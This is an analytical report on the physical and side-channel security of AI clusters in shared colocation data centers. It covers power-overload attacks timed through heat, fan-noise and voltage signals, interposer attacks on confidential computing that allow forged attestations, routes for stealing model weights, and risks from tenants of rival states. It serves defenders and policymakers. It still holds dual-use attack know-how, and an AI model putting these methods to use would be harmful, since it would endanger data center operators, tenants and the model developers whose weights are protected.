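The extra 6 kilowatts are usually harmless, because even at full power the tenant can cause an overload only when the others are using more than 170 kilowatts, or 81 percent of what they bought. The tenant could use every such opportunity by running at full power all the time, but then the operator could cut it off for breaking the contract. To avoid that, it needs to know when the others are using enough power for an overload to be possible.

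Islam and colleagues say that operators sell 120 percent of their capacity on average. Their evidence is thin. They cite a lawsuit involving the operator Terremark, a consultant's guide and a paper about Facebook's own data centers. A tenant should ask how much capacity its operator has sold on the UPS that feeds the tenant's cage.

Circuit breakers tolerate a brief overload but trip if it lasts several minutes. In a building with spare equipment, an overload may have no immediate effect. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two power paths that can each carry 200 kilowatts. A load of 220 kilowatts splits into 110 on each path, and everything keeps running. But if one path fails, the other has to carry all 220, and its breaker trips.

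The 2017 study estimates that if overloads occurred 5 percent of the time, expected outages in such a building would rise from 26 minutes a year to 6.6 hours. The higher figure is probably too high, because it implies that each path alone is down for about 62 hours a year, while the same study gives 29 hours for a building with no redundancy. Using 29 hours for each path lowers the estimate to about 3 hours.

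### Reading a neighbor's power use

A side channel leaks information through a physical effect, such as heat, noise or voltage. Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren, then both at the University of California, Riverside, studied with colleagues three side channels that a tenant could use to detect when its neighbors are busy.

The first is heat, because warm air from one tenant's servers can drift a few meters and enter another's. The 2017 study used power records from Facebook, Baidu and two research computing centers to simulate a hall with 48 cabinets, six of which belonged to a hostile tenant. With six temperature sensors and a rough model of the room's airflow, the tenant estimated its neighbors' total power with an average error of about 3 percent, though much of that power hardly varies and is therefore easier to estimate. The airflow model was essential, since a tenant that acted whenever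 its own air got warm caught only about 4 percent of its opportunities to attack.

The second is the noise of server fans, which usually speed up as the servers work harder. The researchers put four microphones in a university data center with 14 cabinets. They had only one real cabinet to act as a neighbor, so they used loudspeakers playing recorded fan noise to simulate two more. They estimated a year of results by shuffling half-hour pieces of a single day's recording. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) later used a neural network to sort server power into four levels from sound recorded at Riverside.

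The third is voltage. A server's power supply switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which leaves a faint ripple on the wiring it shares with other servers. The ripple grows as the server uses more power. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) tested this with 13 real servers on one distribution unit, divided among three ordinary tenants and a hostile one. The ripple from each ordinary tenant's servers closely followed their power use, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

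The researchers could tell the tenants apart because their power supplies switched at different rates. Two tenants with the same model of server would probably be harder to separate. Islam and Ren only simulated a large hall, using 50 copies of their measurements with some random variation, and accuracy fell slightly.

In the next table, an opportunity is a period when the hostile tenant could overload the shared capacity for at least five minutes by going to full power. In each test, the tenant did this no more than about 10 percent of the time.

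| Side channel | Test | Opportunities caught | Attempts that worked | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Simulated 200 kW hall | 54% | 53% | Warm air reaching the tenant's servers |
| Sound | Data center room, 13 kW modeled capacity | 54% | 48% | Fans that speed up with load, within a few meters |
| Voltage | 13 servers, 1.25 kW capacity | 64% | 50% | Alternating-current wiring shared with the neighbors |

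About half of the attempts in each test failed. The researchers never overloaded a real building. They used power records to work out when an overload would have happened, so the results are better evidence that one tenant can sense another's activity than that a tenant can cause an outage. There seems to be no public case of a tenant attacking a data center this way.

The motive is also unusual, because an outage would cut off the hostile tenant too. The 2017 study suggests that a rival operator might pay for the attack, and estimates the tenant's costs at $49,000 to $309,000 a year, depending on how much capacity it rents. That is much less than the millions of dollars in losses the study estimates, but the loss estimate depends on the same outage calculation.

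### Defenses and later work

The surest defense is for the operator to sell no more power than it has, though it would lose revenue. The others mostly deal with one side channel at a time:

- **Heat.** The operator can seal off the hot or cold aisles so that less warm air reaches other servers. In the simulation, sealing in 99 percent of the hot air left the hostile tenant only slightly better off than if it had guessed. A 2014 Uptime Institute survey found that a fifth of data centers had no such containment, but Islam and colleagues described it as increasingly common by 2018.
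- **Sound.** Soundproof cabinets muffle the fans but need special cooling. Running the fans at full speed all the time hides changes in load but wastes a lot of energy.
- **Voltage.** Filters can weaken the ripple. Supplying servers with direct current would remove its source, but every server would need a new power supply.

An operator can also compare each tenant's meter readings with the building's peaks. A tenant that repeatedly goes to full power just as the other tenants are busy is worth investigating, however it learned the timing. The pattern is harder to spot if the tenant has spread its servers over several accounts.

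Power meters don't always show how much heat a tenant produces. In *A First Look at Thermal Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, Shao, Islam and Ren (2019) found that a tenant could use batteries inside its servers to produce more heat than its metered power would suggest, and so overload the cooling while staying within its power contract. Their *Heat Behind the Meter* studies the same problem in edge colocation, or small shared sites close to users. Measuring the temperature and flow of the air or water leaving each tenant's space should help an operator notice the extra heat.

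Gao, Xu and colleagues found in *Reduced Cooling Redundancy* (2018) that deliberate overheating could slow servers, create hot spots around them and cause the cooling to fail. A review, *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021), cites a finding that an attack on 2 percent of servers can affect temperatures throughout a data center. Spare cooling capacity makes these effects less likely, but leaving it idle is expensive.

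### How AI clusters change the picture

The side-channel experiments involved very little power by AI standards. One of Nvidia's GB200 cabinets draws about 120 kilowatts, more than half of what all 48 cabinets shared in the 2017 simulation. A company with dozens of them will often rent a dedicated block of power with its own UPS and distribution units, which a small neighbor can't overload because it isn't connected to them. But the cluster may still share the building's utility feed, generators and chillers with other tenants.

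AI training also creates power swings, because the chips often wait for each other and their power use can rise and fall together. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that tens of thousands of chips changing their power use at once could cause swings of tens of megawatts.

Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, measured the effect on a single workstation chip. A well-optimized training job drew nearly constant power, while a poorly optimized one alternated between high and low. The researchers then used measurements of the second kind to model whole facilities. The last column applies their results to a facility that averages 10 megawatts:

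| Modeled workload | Swing, as a share of average power | Swing at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| One training job dominates | 58% | 5.8 MW |
| Many jobs with different rhythms | 12% | 1.2 MW |
| Three large jobs use 40% of the power | 29% | 2.9 MW |

Nobody coordinated the jobs in the third case, and their rhythms were similar, so they kept drifting in and out of step. A real cluster may behave differently from a model based on one chip. The cluster's developer also has good reason to optimize the training job, since idle chips are expensive.

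Overselling is riskier with tenants like these because it relies on many unrelated loads averaging out, and a training run can keep its chips busy for weeks. Suppose eight tenants have each bought 30 kilowatts on the 200-kilowatt equipment. If four run training jobs at 95 percent of their purchase and the other four use 75 percent, the total is 204 kilowatts, which overloads the equipment without any malice. A contract with an 80 percent limit would forbid the four training tenants' usage.

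Alexakis and colleagues mainly worry that someone could rent many computers under false names and make their power use swing in unison to disturb the electricity grid. This person would need only accounts with a company that rents out computers, not a cage. To see whether such a swing would be noticeable outside a building, the researchers varied the load on part of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers once a second. The voltage in a laboratory about a kilometer away, on the same substation, moved by 0.2 volts in the same rhythm.

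The researchers knew what rhythm to look for, and they used ordinary processors because the AI chips weren't available yet. Still, the test shows that a slow swing can travel much further than heat or fan noise. According to their paper, a facility's power equipment absorbs most fast variations but lets through variations slower than about 10 cycles a second. A dedicated UPS would therefore probably hide the ripple that Islam and Ren measured, but not the slower rhythm of a training run.

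Liquid cooling weakens the heat and sound side channels because more of the heat leaves through pipes and the fans move less air. It also makes the cluster more dependent on the building's pumps. If the water stops, the chips soon have to slow down or shut off.

### What the signals give away

The operator meters its tenants' power use, so it doesn't need a side channel to see it. A vendor that monitors the equipment, or anyone who breaks into the control system, may also see the readings. For an AI company, this is probably a bigger exposure than a neighboring tenant using a microphone to estimate its power use.

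Power readings can show roughly how many chips a company has and when they are busy. If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a lasting rise of 3 megawatts suggests about 2,000 more chips in use. Weeks of steady high power followed by a sudden drop might mean a training run has finished or crashed. A rival could use this to guess when a new model is coming.

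The company can hide some of this by smoothing its power use, with batteries or by giving idle chips meaningless work. Alexakis and colleagues say that one industry method of reshaping the chips' power use wastes a lot of energy. Smoothing also doesn't hide the cluster's size. More cheaply, the company can use the contract to limit who sees the meter readings and how long the operator keeps them.

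None of these studies recovered data from a neighbor's computers, let alone model weights. Recovering weights this way is very unlikely because they contain so much information. A neighbor who could learn 10 bits about the weights every second would need about 25,000 years to copy all 8 trillion bits of the example model from the previous section. Even that rate is a high estimate, since a reading that combines the power of many servers probably contains no useful information about any individual weight.

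This argument doesn't rule out the theft of something short, such as a 256-bit encryption key. Researchers have recovered keys by measuring a chip's power use directly, and they have recovered the weights of very small neural networks by measuring radio emissions right next to a processor. Those measurements are far more precise than anything a neighbor could get from the building's wiring, and they would usually require access to the tenant's cage.

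A standard security certificate may not cover such measurements. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards rarely recommend strong enough controls on these emissions outside classified sites.

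## AI clusters in rented halls and what physical access reaches

AI companies rent anything from a few cabinets to whole buildings, and the size of the space largely determines who else can get near their machines. In filings and announcements, they usually disclose how much power they rent, but less often what kind of space they rent.

### Which AI companies rent space

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts in total at the end of 2025, averaging about 20 megawatts each. Two years earlier, the company had 10 sites averaging 7 megawatts. Its smaller sites support inference (running a finished model to answer requests) close to customers. Its larger sites can also support training.

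The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports Full Year 2025 Revenue of $5.1 Billion* says that CoreWeave has contracted for about 3.1 gigawatts from multiple providers. At least one of them, the American developer Applied Digital, rents CoreWeave whole buildings. In 2025 it announced leases for 400 megawatts at a North Dakota campus, in three buildings of 100 to 150 megawatts each. OpenAI and Meta both have contracts with CoreWeave worth billions of dollars, so their models may run in rented buildings.

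Together AI, another AI cloud company, is a tenant of Equinix. Its chief revenue officer says it buys chips from Nvidia and deploys them in Equinix facilities, according to Futurum Group's *Beyond Raw Compute*. The three companies plan to sell an inference service together from early 2027, and Equinix says it will support more than 200 open-source models. eWeek's *Equinix Inference Exchange Targets Q1 2027* reports that customers will be able to share machines or have their own, but that Equinix hasn't disclosed the first locations or hardware details. It is therefore unclear whether the machines will be in cages, suites or halls.

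Equinix's *What Is an AI Factory?* lists a 2025 announcement of a Helsinki deployment by Groq, which designs its own AI chips. Equinix also offers ready-made AI systems from Cisco and Nvidia to businesses that want to run AI in its data centers (Equinix, 2026).

Anyone can download an open-source model, so nobody needs to break into a data center to get one. RAND, an American research organization, likewise says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it publicly. A customer of a service that runs an open-source model may still have secrets on the machines, such as its own modified version of the model or the questions its staff ask.

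Most of Digital Realty's new business appears to be in large blocks of capacity. In the first quarter of 2026, its share of new bookings was worth $423 million a year in rent. Leases of up to one megawatt contributed $79 million, or 19 percent, and interconnection another $19 million. Most of the rest presumably came from larger leases. MarketBeat reports that the company's chief revenue officer said hyperscale customers were interested "wherever we have large capacity blocks", for general cloud services as well as AI.

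None of these companies has said that a leading developer's private model runs in a mesh cage in a shared hall, but they rarely describe their space in enough detail to rule it out.

### Which AI uses fit in a cage

The ten-cabinet cage in Equinix's example has a power cap of roughly 45 kilowatts. One GB200 NVL72, the 72-chip Nvidia cabinet that CoreWeave uses, draws about 120 kilowatts, which is about 2.7 times the cap for the whole cage and nearly 27 times the average per cabinet under that cap.

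The 45 kW figure is an example, and a tenant can contract for more. The combined power ratings of the cabinets in a cage can't exceed the cage's cap, so a GB200 cabinet needs a cage with a cap of at least 120 kW. It also needs liquid cooling, which many older halls don't have.

Smaller AI systems are easier to fit. Nvidia's DGX B200, an air-cooled server with eight chips, draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. At full power, three of them would use about 43 of the cage's 45 kilowatts, leaving about 2 for the other seven cabinets.

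The table compares four deployments with Equinix's example:

| Deployment | Power | Example cages with the same power | Space it would probably need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DGX B200 server (8 chips) | 14.3 kW | 0.3 | Ordinary cage |
| One GB200 cabinet (72 chips) | 120 kW | 2.7 | Suite or high-power cage with liquid cooling |
| 14 GB200 cabinets (1,008 chips) | 1.7 MW | 37 | Data hall, or a large suite |
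| CoreWeave's average site | 20 MW | 440 | Several halls or a whole building |

An ordinary cage suits a company that runs a finished model for its own staff or adapts a small one. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so it needs at least a hall.

However, a cage much too small for training can still hold a complete model. The eight chips in a DGX B200 have a total of 1.44 terabytes of memory, enough for the one-terabyte example model. Suppose a developer trains a model in its own guarded building, then runs it from small cages in 20 cities to give users faster answers. Shared buildings now hold at least 20 full copies of the weights, and a thief needs to steal only one. The number of places that hold a copy may therefore matter more for protecting weights than the size of the largest cluster.

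### What someone at the rack could reach

A person at an open cabinet could reach the servers' memory and disks, the small computers that manage them, the cables between them, and the chips. Besides locks, a tenant has four main defenses:

| Defense | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Makes a disk unreadable without its key | A running machine, which has the key in memory |
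| Secure boot | Lets a machine start only software with a valid signature | Added hardware, and flaws in the signed software |
| Tamper evidence | Shows that someone has opened a server, with seals or a switch in the case | The opening itself, which it doesn't prevent |
| Confidential computing | Keeps data in use hidden from the machine's own administrators | Physical attacks on the memory |

The weights in a chip's memory disappear soon after the power goes off, so someone who unplugs a server and carries it away probably couldn't recover them from the chips. The server is more exposed while it is running.

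**Disks.** A training run regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint, so it can resume after a crash. A checkpoint contains the current weights and other numbers needed to continue training. Finished weights may be on disk too. CoreWeave's storage system, for example, speeds up loading by keeping copies of data on the AI servers. A developer should ask whether the copies are encrypted and what happens to them when a job ends.

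*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the American policy institute IAPS, describes model weights as unusually easy to defend because a file of several terabytes is hard to send out secretly and impossible to memorize. This is a good reason to limit outgoing network traffic, but file size offers less protection against someone at the rack, because a one-terabyte model fits on a drive small enough to pass through most cage mesh. As with failed disks, the best protection is encryption with the key stored elsewhere.

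Most servers contain a management controller, a second, smaller computer that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. It usually has its own network connection. IAPS lists these management networks among the ways stolen weights could leave a data center, so a tenant that limits outgoing data needs to limit it on these networks too. Secure boot can stop a controller from loading altered software, but the maker's own software may have flaws. RAND cites flaws in low-level server software that put millions of data center machines at risk.

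**Cables.** If the cluster's internal traffic isn't encrypted, the tenant is relying on the cage to keep people away from the cables.

Encryption doesn't lower a stolen chip's resale value, so a tenant has to rely on locks, cameras and regular checks of serial numbers. The checks should include parts inside the servers, since the seals and lists that protect a shipment only show its condition on arrival.

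**Training methods.** The cluster may also hold the code and settings used to train the developer's model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away a valuable technique. A technician's photograph couldn't capture the model's weights, but it could capture code or settings on a screen, so tenants should avoid displaying them in the cage.

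### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing addresses the main weakness of disk encryption, which is that a running machine needs its data in readable form. The tenant's software runs in a virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer, and the processor encrypts that part's memory with a key that the rest of the computer's software never gets.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing works on an AI server. Intel's version, called TDX, protects the memory of the main processor. Nvidia's version extends the protection to its AI chips by encrypting their link to the processor, as well as NVLink, the fast connection between AI chips in the same system. The protection covers the model's weights, users' questions and the model's answers.

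The developer needs to verify that a distant machine has these protections switched on, so the hardware signs a statement about itself and the software it is running. This step is called attestation. The developer's system checks the statement and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the check passes.

This is useful in colocation, which involves a long chain of companies. A cloud provider's administrators, or anyone who broke into their accounts, could repair and restart the machine without being able to read the weights.

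The protection has limits even against remote attackers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that it doesn't protect data on its way to a disk or network, so that data needs ordinary encryption. The hardware will also run the developer's own software even if it has a flaw that leaks the weights.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable governments, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depends on the main processor's protection. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection may therefore expose the AI chip too. They also call for tamper protection around the AI chip's cores and memory, because data is unencrypted there during a calculation.

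A rented cluster may not have confidential computing. Intel's and AMD's protections are built around virtual machines, but CoreWeave runs its main service without the software that divides a computer into virtual machines, because the chips run faster without it. Nvidia has advertised Vera Rubin, the successor to its GB200 cabinets, as its first system to offer confidential computing across a whole cabinet. This suggests that a GB200 cabinet can't protect all 72 of its chips together.

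### The memory attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its processor.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Mostly the WireTap universities |
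| Cost of parts | Under $50 | About $1,000 or less | Under $1,000 |
| Server memory | DDR4, the older type | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Products affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia's attestation |
| Access needed | A server's motherboard | The server | The server, plus control of its operating system |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* both put the parts for WireTap, an attack on SGX, at around $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, and the main protection is keeping people away from the server.

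*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. The processor always encrypts identical data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone watching the memory can learn from the repetition. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix this in existing processors with a software update. An earlier attack, BadRAM, was easier to deal with. AMD responded by adding a check when the machine starts, and the machine's attestation shows whether the check has finished.

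TEE.fail matters for AI mainly because it undermines attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a secret key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, and used it to forge attestations from machines with no protection. They could also run AI software unprotected and still pass Nvidia's check by presenting a valid attestation from a different computer.

Suppose a developer's system sends the key to its weights to any machine with a valid attestation. Someone with a forged attestation and a copy of the encrypted file could receive the key on an unprotected machine and read the weights there, without pulling a terabyte of data through the interposer. As with the side channels in the building's wiring, the practical danger is the theft of a short secret that gives access to much more data.

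The researchers tested several services that ran on confidential computing, many of them connected with cryptocurrency. They didn't attack an AI developer's cluster, and there seems to be no public case of anyone using these methods in a working data center.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attacks they promise to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that processors from its fourth-generation Xeon onward are affected and says that the research "does not change" this position. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that AMD takes the same position.

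Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, rejects this defense. He writes in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *AMD SEV-SNP*, by contrast, argues that the attacks confirm the vendors were right to exclude physical access from their promises.

Customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the machine. KU Leuven describes the technology as a way to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself", and names data center maintenance staff as one possible route to the motherboard. The vendors are right that they never promised to stop someone who opens the server, but if the technology is safe only in a building with trustworthy staff, customers still have to trust those staff.

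*TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centers resist these attacks better than other places, because someone has to install the device on the machine. Colocation buildings have guards too, but a tenant might also worry about the operator's own technicians, and Equinix's remote hands service routinely replaces memory. A tenant that relies on confidential computing should send its own engineer for any job that involves opening a server.

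Colocation's division of labor may make the TEE.fail attack slightly harder, because the attack requires control of the server's operating system as well as access to the hardware. The colocation operator's technician normally has no login, and the cloud provider's remote administrator may never visit the building, so they would have to work together unless one could get the other's access. A cloud provider's own repair engineer might have both kinds of access, so the provider should divide them between different employees.

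The tenant can also take these steps:

- **Approve individual processors.** Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors in known, secure places. A tenant with its own servers can list them easily. This should block forged statements from a stranger's machine, but not an attack on a machine that is on the list.
- **Investigate unplanned restarts.** Someone normally has to shut a server down to work on its memory. If a server goes offline just after a cabinet door opens, the tenant should inspect it before sending it any keys.
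- **Keep the keys elsewhere.** A server that has restarted should have to ask a system outside the building for its disk key. Someone on the tenant's staff can then refuse.

### RAND's physical routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 study predates these three attacks but anticipated the general problem. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Seven involve physical access:

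- reaching the sensitive machines directly
- leaving infected devices, such as USB drives, for staff to plug in
- getting at staff devices elsewhere, such as a laptop in a hotel room
- getting past digital locks, cameras and alarms
- defeating the protective hardware around a secret
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover

Sharing a building mostly affects direct access. RAND warns that maintenance workers, cleaners and support staff can provide a way in if they can enter the room, even if their work has nothing to do with the sensitive machine. In a shared hall, people working for other tenants can also enter the room, though the cage still keeps them from touching the machine.

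Cages and suites make little difference to some of the other routes, such as attacks on a laptop in a hotel or a military takeover. RAND's example of a military takeover is Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup. Its example of an armed break-in is the 2007 robbery at C I Host in Chicago.

RAND also argues that encryption alone won't stop someone with physical access. An intruder could leave behind a device or software that records a key the next time an authorized person uses the machine. So even an encrypted server needs to be inspected if someone may have been alone with it.

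The study rated how feasible each route was for different kinds of attackers, but these ratings don't translate directly into odds for a colocation cage. They are generally for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, while a large operator has guards and several locked doors. The experts also disagreed more about physical access than about ordinary hacking, but they agreed that insiders were a significant risk. This fits the evidence from colocation, where many people have a legitimate reason to be in the building.

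RAND reports that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches involved some physical element. This figure shows that physical theft of data is common, but it covers organizations of all kinds, so it is probably weak evidence about guarded data centers.

The 2024 study defined five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, which is meant to resist advanced criminals and insiders. This was a personal estimate from someone working on the level 5 standard, and developers may have improved since.

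RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running finished models at level 5, which goes further than adding defenses to an ordinary rented hall. Among other measures, the facilities would restrict physical access and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions would make the facilities unsuitable for most uses, and recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. A company offering a public chatbot would struggle to work this way because its users need constant access to the model.

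### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing model weights through a colocation site. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second, and neither involved a break-in at a data center. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and someone posted the weights online within days. In January 2024, Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models.

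In both cases, the weights leaked through someone the developer had chosen to share them with. A developer that gives copies to many partners may therefore reduce its risk more by limiting those copies than by moving from a cage to a suite. But the public is more likely to learn of leaks like these than of thefts. Both models appeared online, while a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret. National security experts told RAND's researchers that the public never learns about the vast majority of attacks by the most capable governments.

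Copying a disk is harder to notice than stealing a server because no hardware goes missing. If a technician copied an unencrypted disk during an authorized repair, the gate log would record only an ordinary visit.

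## Tenants from rival states and the rules on sharing a building

A foreign government could seek an AI company's secrets through another company that rents space in the same building. Shah and Feldman argue in their Lawfare article that this route is easy and that the US government has mostly ignored it. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman is a Yale law student who has built AI tools for several federal agencies.

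Shah and Feldman claim that American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same building, especially in Southeast Asia, and that China's intelligence laws bind the Chinese companies. By their account, someone who is regularly in the building, as a tenant or a technician, can get past the badge readers, cameras and logs, and could then plant a spying device near another company's machines or swap in an altered part that sends data out. They think this takes less effort than a complicated hack and is easier abroad, where American oversight is weaker.

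The paper's opening example is a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024. The case is only loosely comparable to rival states' tenants sharing a building. The facility was a cryptocurrency mine, and the officials were worried about its proximity to the missiles, not its proximity to another company's servers.

### What a neighbor can reach

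Shah and Feldman write that an American company could be training its most advanced models "inches" from a Chinese tenant. Two companies with single cabinets in a shared cage can be that close, since the cabinets stand side by side. Equipment in private cages is further apart. With the three-foot aisles that Equinix's floor allotment implies, the rows on either side of a mesh wall would be about six feet apart. Tenants in separate halls have a solid wall or a floor between them.

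But training a leading model takes at least a whole hall, so the warning makes more sense for a finished model that a company runs from a few servers near its users.

A Chinese tenant's engineer can walk the same corridors as any other tenant's engineer, but she can't open anyone else's cage. This matters because the two attacks in the article need different kinds of access:

- **A device planted nearby** needs only the aisle or the tenant's own cage. But the published experiments with heat, sound and voltage revealed how busy a neighbor's servers were, not what was on them.
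- **An altered part** could expose encryption keys or weights, but someone has to open the victim's server to install it.

So the attack that a lease makes easy yields little, and the more valuable one needs access that a lease doesn't provide.

Shah and Feldman's argument about contractors is stronger. Technicians and repair engineers open servers as part of their job, and a technician working for a foreign government could do serious damage. But that government could recruit a technician without renting a cage. The cage would mainly give its people a reason to be in the building and meet the staff.

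The article also warns that flaws in virtualization software and AI chips sometimes let one tenant see into another's environment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describes the same danger when several customers share hardware. This is mostly a problem for cloud computing, because colocation tenants bring their own machines and the main computers they share are the ones that run the building. A Chinese company that wanted to exploit a flaw in a cloud provider's software could rent a virtual machine online without visiting the site.

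### Whether Southeast Asia shows the pattern

Shah and Feldman's evidence is about the market, and they don't name a building that houses both a leading American model and a Chinese tenant. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on new facilities in Southeast Asia, and American companies want space in the same countries. Vacancies have been near zero for three years, so tenants take whatever space is available.

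A shortage of data center space could lead an AI company to rent in a building it would otherwise avoid. But it also leads large tenants to lease halls and buildings before construction is finished, and a company that leases a whole building doesn't share it with other tenants. The billions that Chinese companies are spending on new facilities may also be going into buildings they don't share.

There is some evidence of Chinese customers and American chips in the same data centers. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia told data center operators in November 2026 that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, which would still allow nearly half of a site's business to be Chinese. The article also mentions the recent discovery of Nvidia's B300 chips in a data center used by China Telecom.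 Neither report mentions an American AI developer in such a building, and Nvidia's limit concerns customers who use the machines remotely and may have no badge to enter the site.

The pattern also appears in the United States. China's state-owned carriers kept network equipment in colocation buildings there even after 2021, when the Federal Communications Commission began revoking their licenses to offer phone service.

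A company renting space in Southeast Asia should probably worry more about who owns the operator than about who rents the next cage. The operator has keys, cameras and power readings that a neighboring tenant normally lacks.

### Replies to the argument

Shah and Feldman cite no case of a tenant stealing from a neighbor, and there seems to be no public one. The most prominent recent spying allegation in the industry concerns Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed also faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. On November 23, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List,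 which restricts the American goods a company can receive. None of these allegations involves access to a neighbor's servers.

The lack of a public case proves little. A better objection to a ban on Chinese tenants is that a spy agency could evade it by using a front company registered elsewhere, since an openly Chinese tenant would be an obvious suspect. A ban would still make spying harder, because the front company would have to be convincing enough to pass the operator's checks.

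The length of a tenant's stay supports Shah and Feldman's view. A company with a five-year lease can wait until a neighbor leaves a cabinet unlocked or moves a server without an escort, whereas a burglar has to succeed in one night. The danger is therefore greatest for a company that runs a private model on open racks in a shared hall abroad and relies on local technicians. Using closed cabinets and its own engineers would remove much of the danger, whatever the neighbors' nationality.

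### Finding out who the neighbors are

Shah and Feldman say that companies with advanced AI systems should at least know who their neighbors are, but add that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. Operators generally keep their customer lists confidential, and many customers want them to. CPNI's advice to keep company names off racks and rooms also helps hide tenants' identities. An AI company that benefits from this secrecy can't easily object to its neighbors having the same protection.

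Public directories fill some of the gap. PeeringDB is a free database in which networks list the buildings where they can connect to others, and internet exchanges often publish member lists. A Chinese carrier or cloud company that wants to exchange traffic has a good reason to appear in both.

These directories usually list the building but not the floor or cage. A company that buys its internet connection from a carrier doesn't need to be listed, and a front company could choose not to be. A search can therefore show that a Chinese network is in a building, but finding none doesn't rule out a Chinese tenant.

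The contract can do more. A tenant that rents a whole hall gets exclusivity automatically. A smaller tenant could ask for one or more of these terms:

- **A yes-or-no answer.** The operator says whether any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent rents space in the same hall, without naming it.
- **Notice.** The operator tells the tenant if the answer changes.
- **A way out.** The tenant may then move to another hall or end the contract without a penalty.
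- **Exclusion.** The operator promises not to rent space in the hall to such companies.

An operator is more likely to agree to notify a tenant about other tenants from rival states than to exclude them, because excluding them would limit whom it can rent to for years. If a reseller holds the contract, the operator may not know who uses the machines, so even an honest answer about who is in the building could be wrong. The tenant should ask whether the answer covers resellers' customers.

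### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed "know-your-customer" rules that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, and to report those that trained certain large AI models. Commerce never finalized the rules, and Shah and Feldman call them effectively dead.

The rule would probably have missed most colocation neighbors because it applied to companies that rent out computing, not to those that rent out space. Customers also wouldn't have learned about one another from it, because the reports would have gone to the government.

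### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came closer to regulating the building itself. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. A company whose data centers met a list of conditions could become a "validated end user" and avoid applying for a license for each shipment.

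Those conditions are in Supplement No. 10, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. Paragraphs 13 to 18 cover security. In the table, "China" stands for all the countries the rule restricted, mainly those under US arms embargoes.

| Paragraph | Main requirements | What they would mean in a shared building |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Ownership | No Chinese ownership, control or influence | Covers the validated company, its parents and its subsidiaries, not other tenants |
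| 14. Baseline security | Tamper detection, no windows in server areas, and roving guards or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response; an outside assessor checks compliance with federal security controls every year | The operator would have to provide much of this |
| 15. AI security | Weights on devices that no other organization uses, and limits on how fast data can leave | Separates machines, not rooms |
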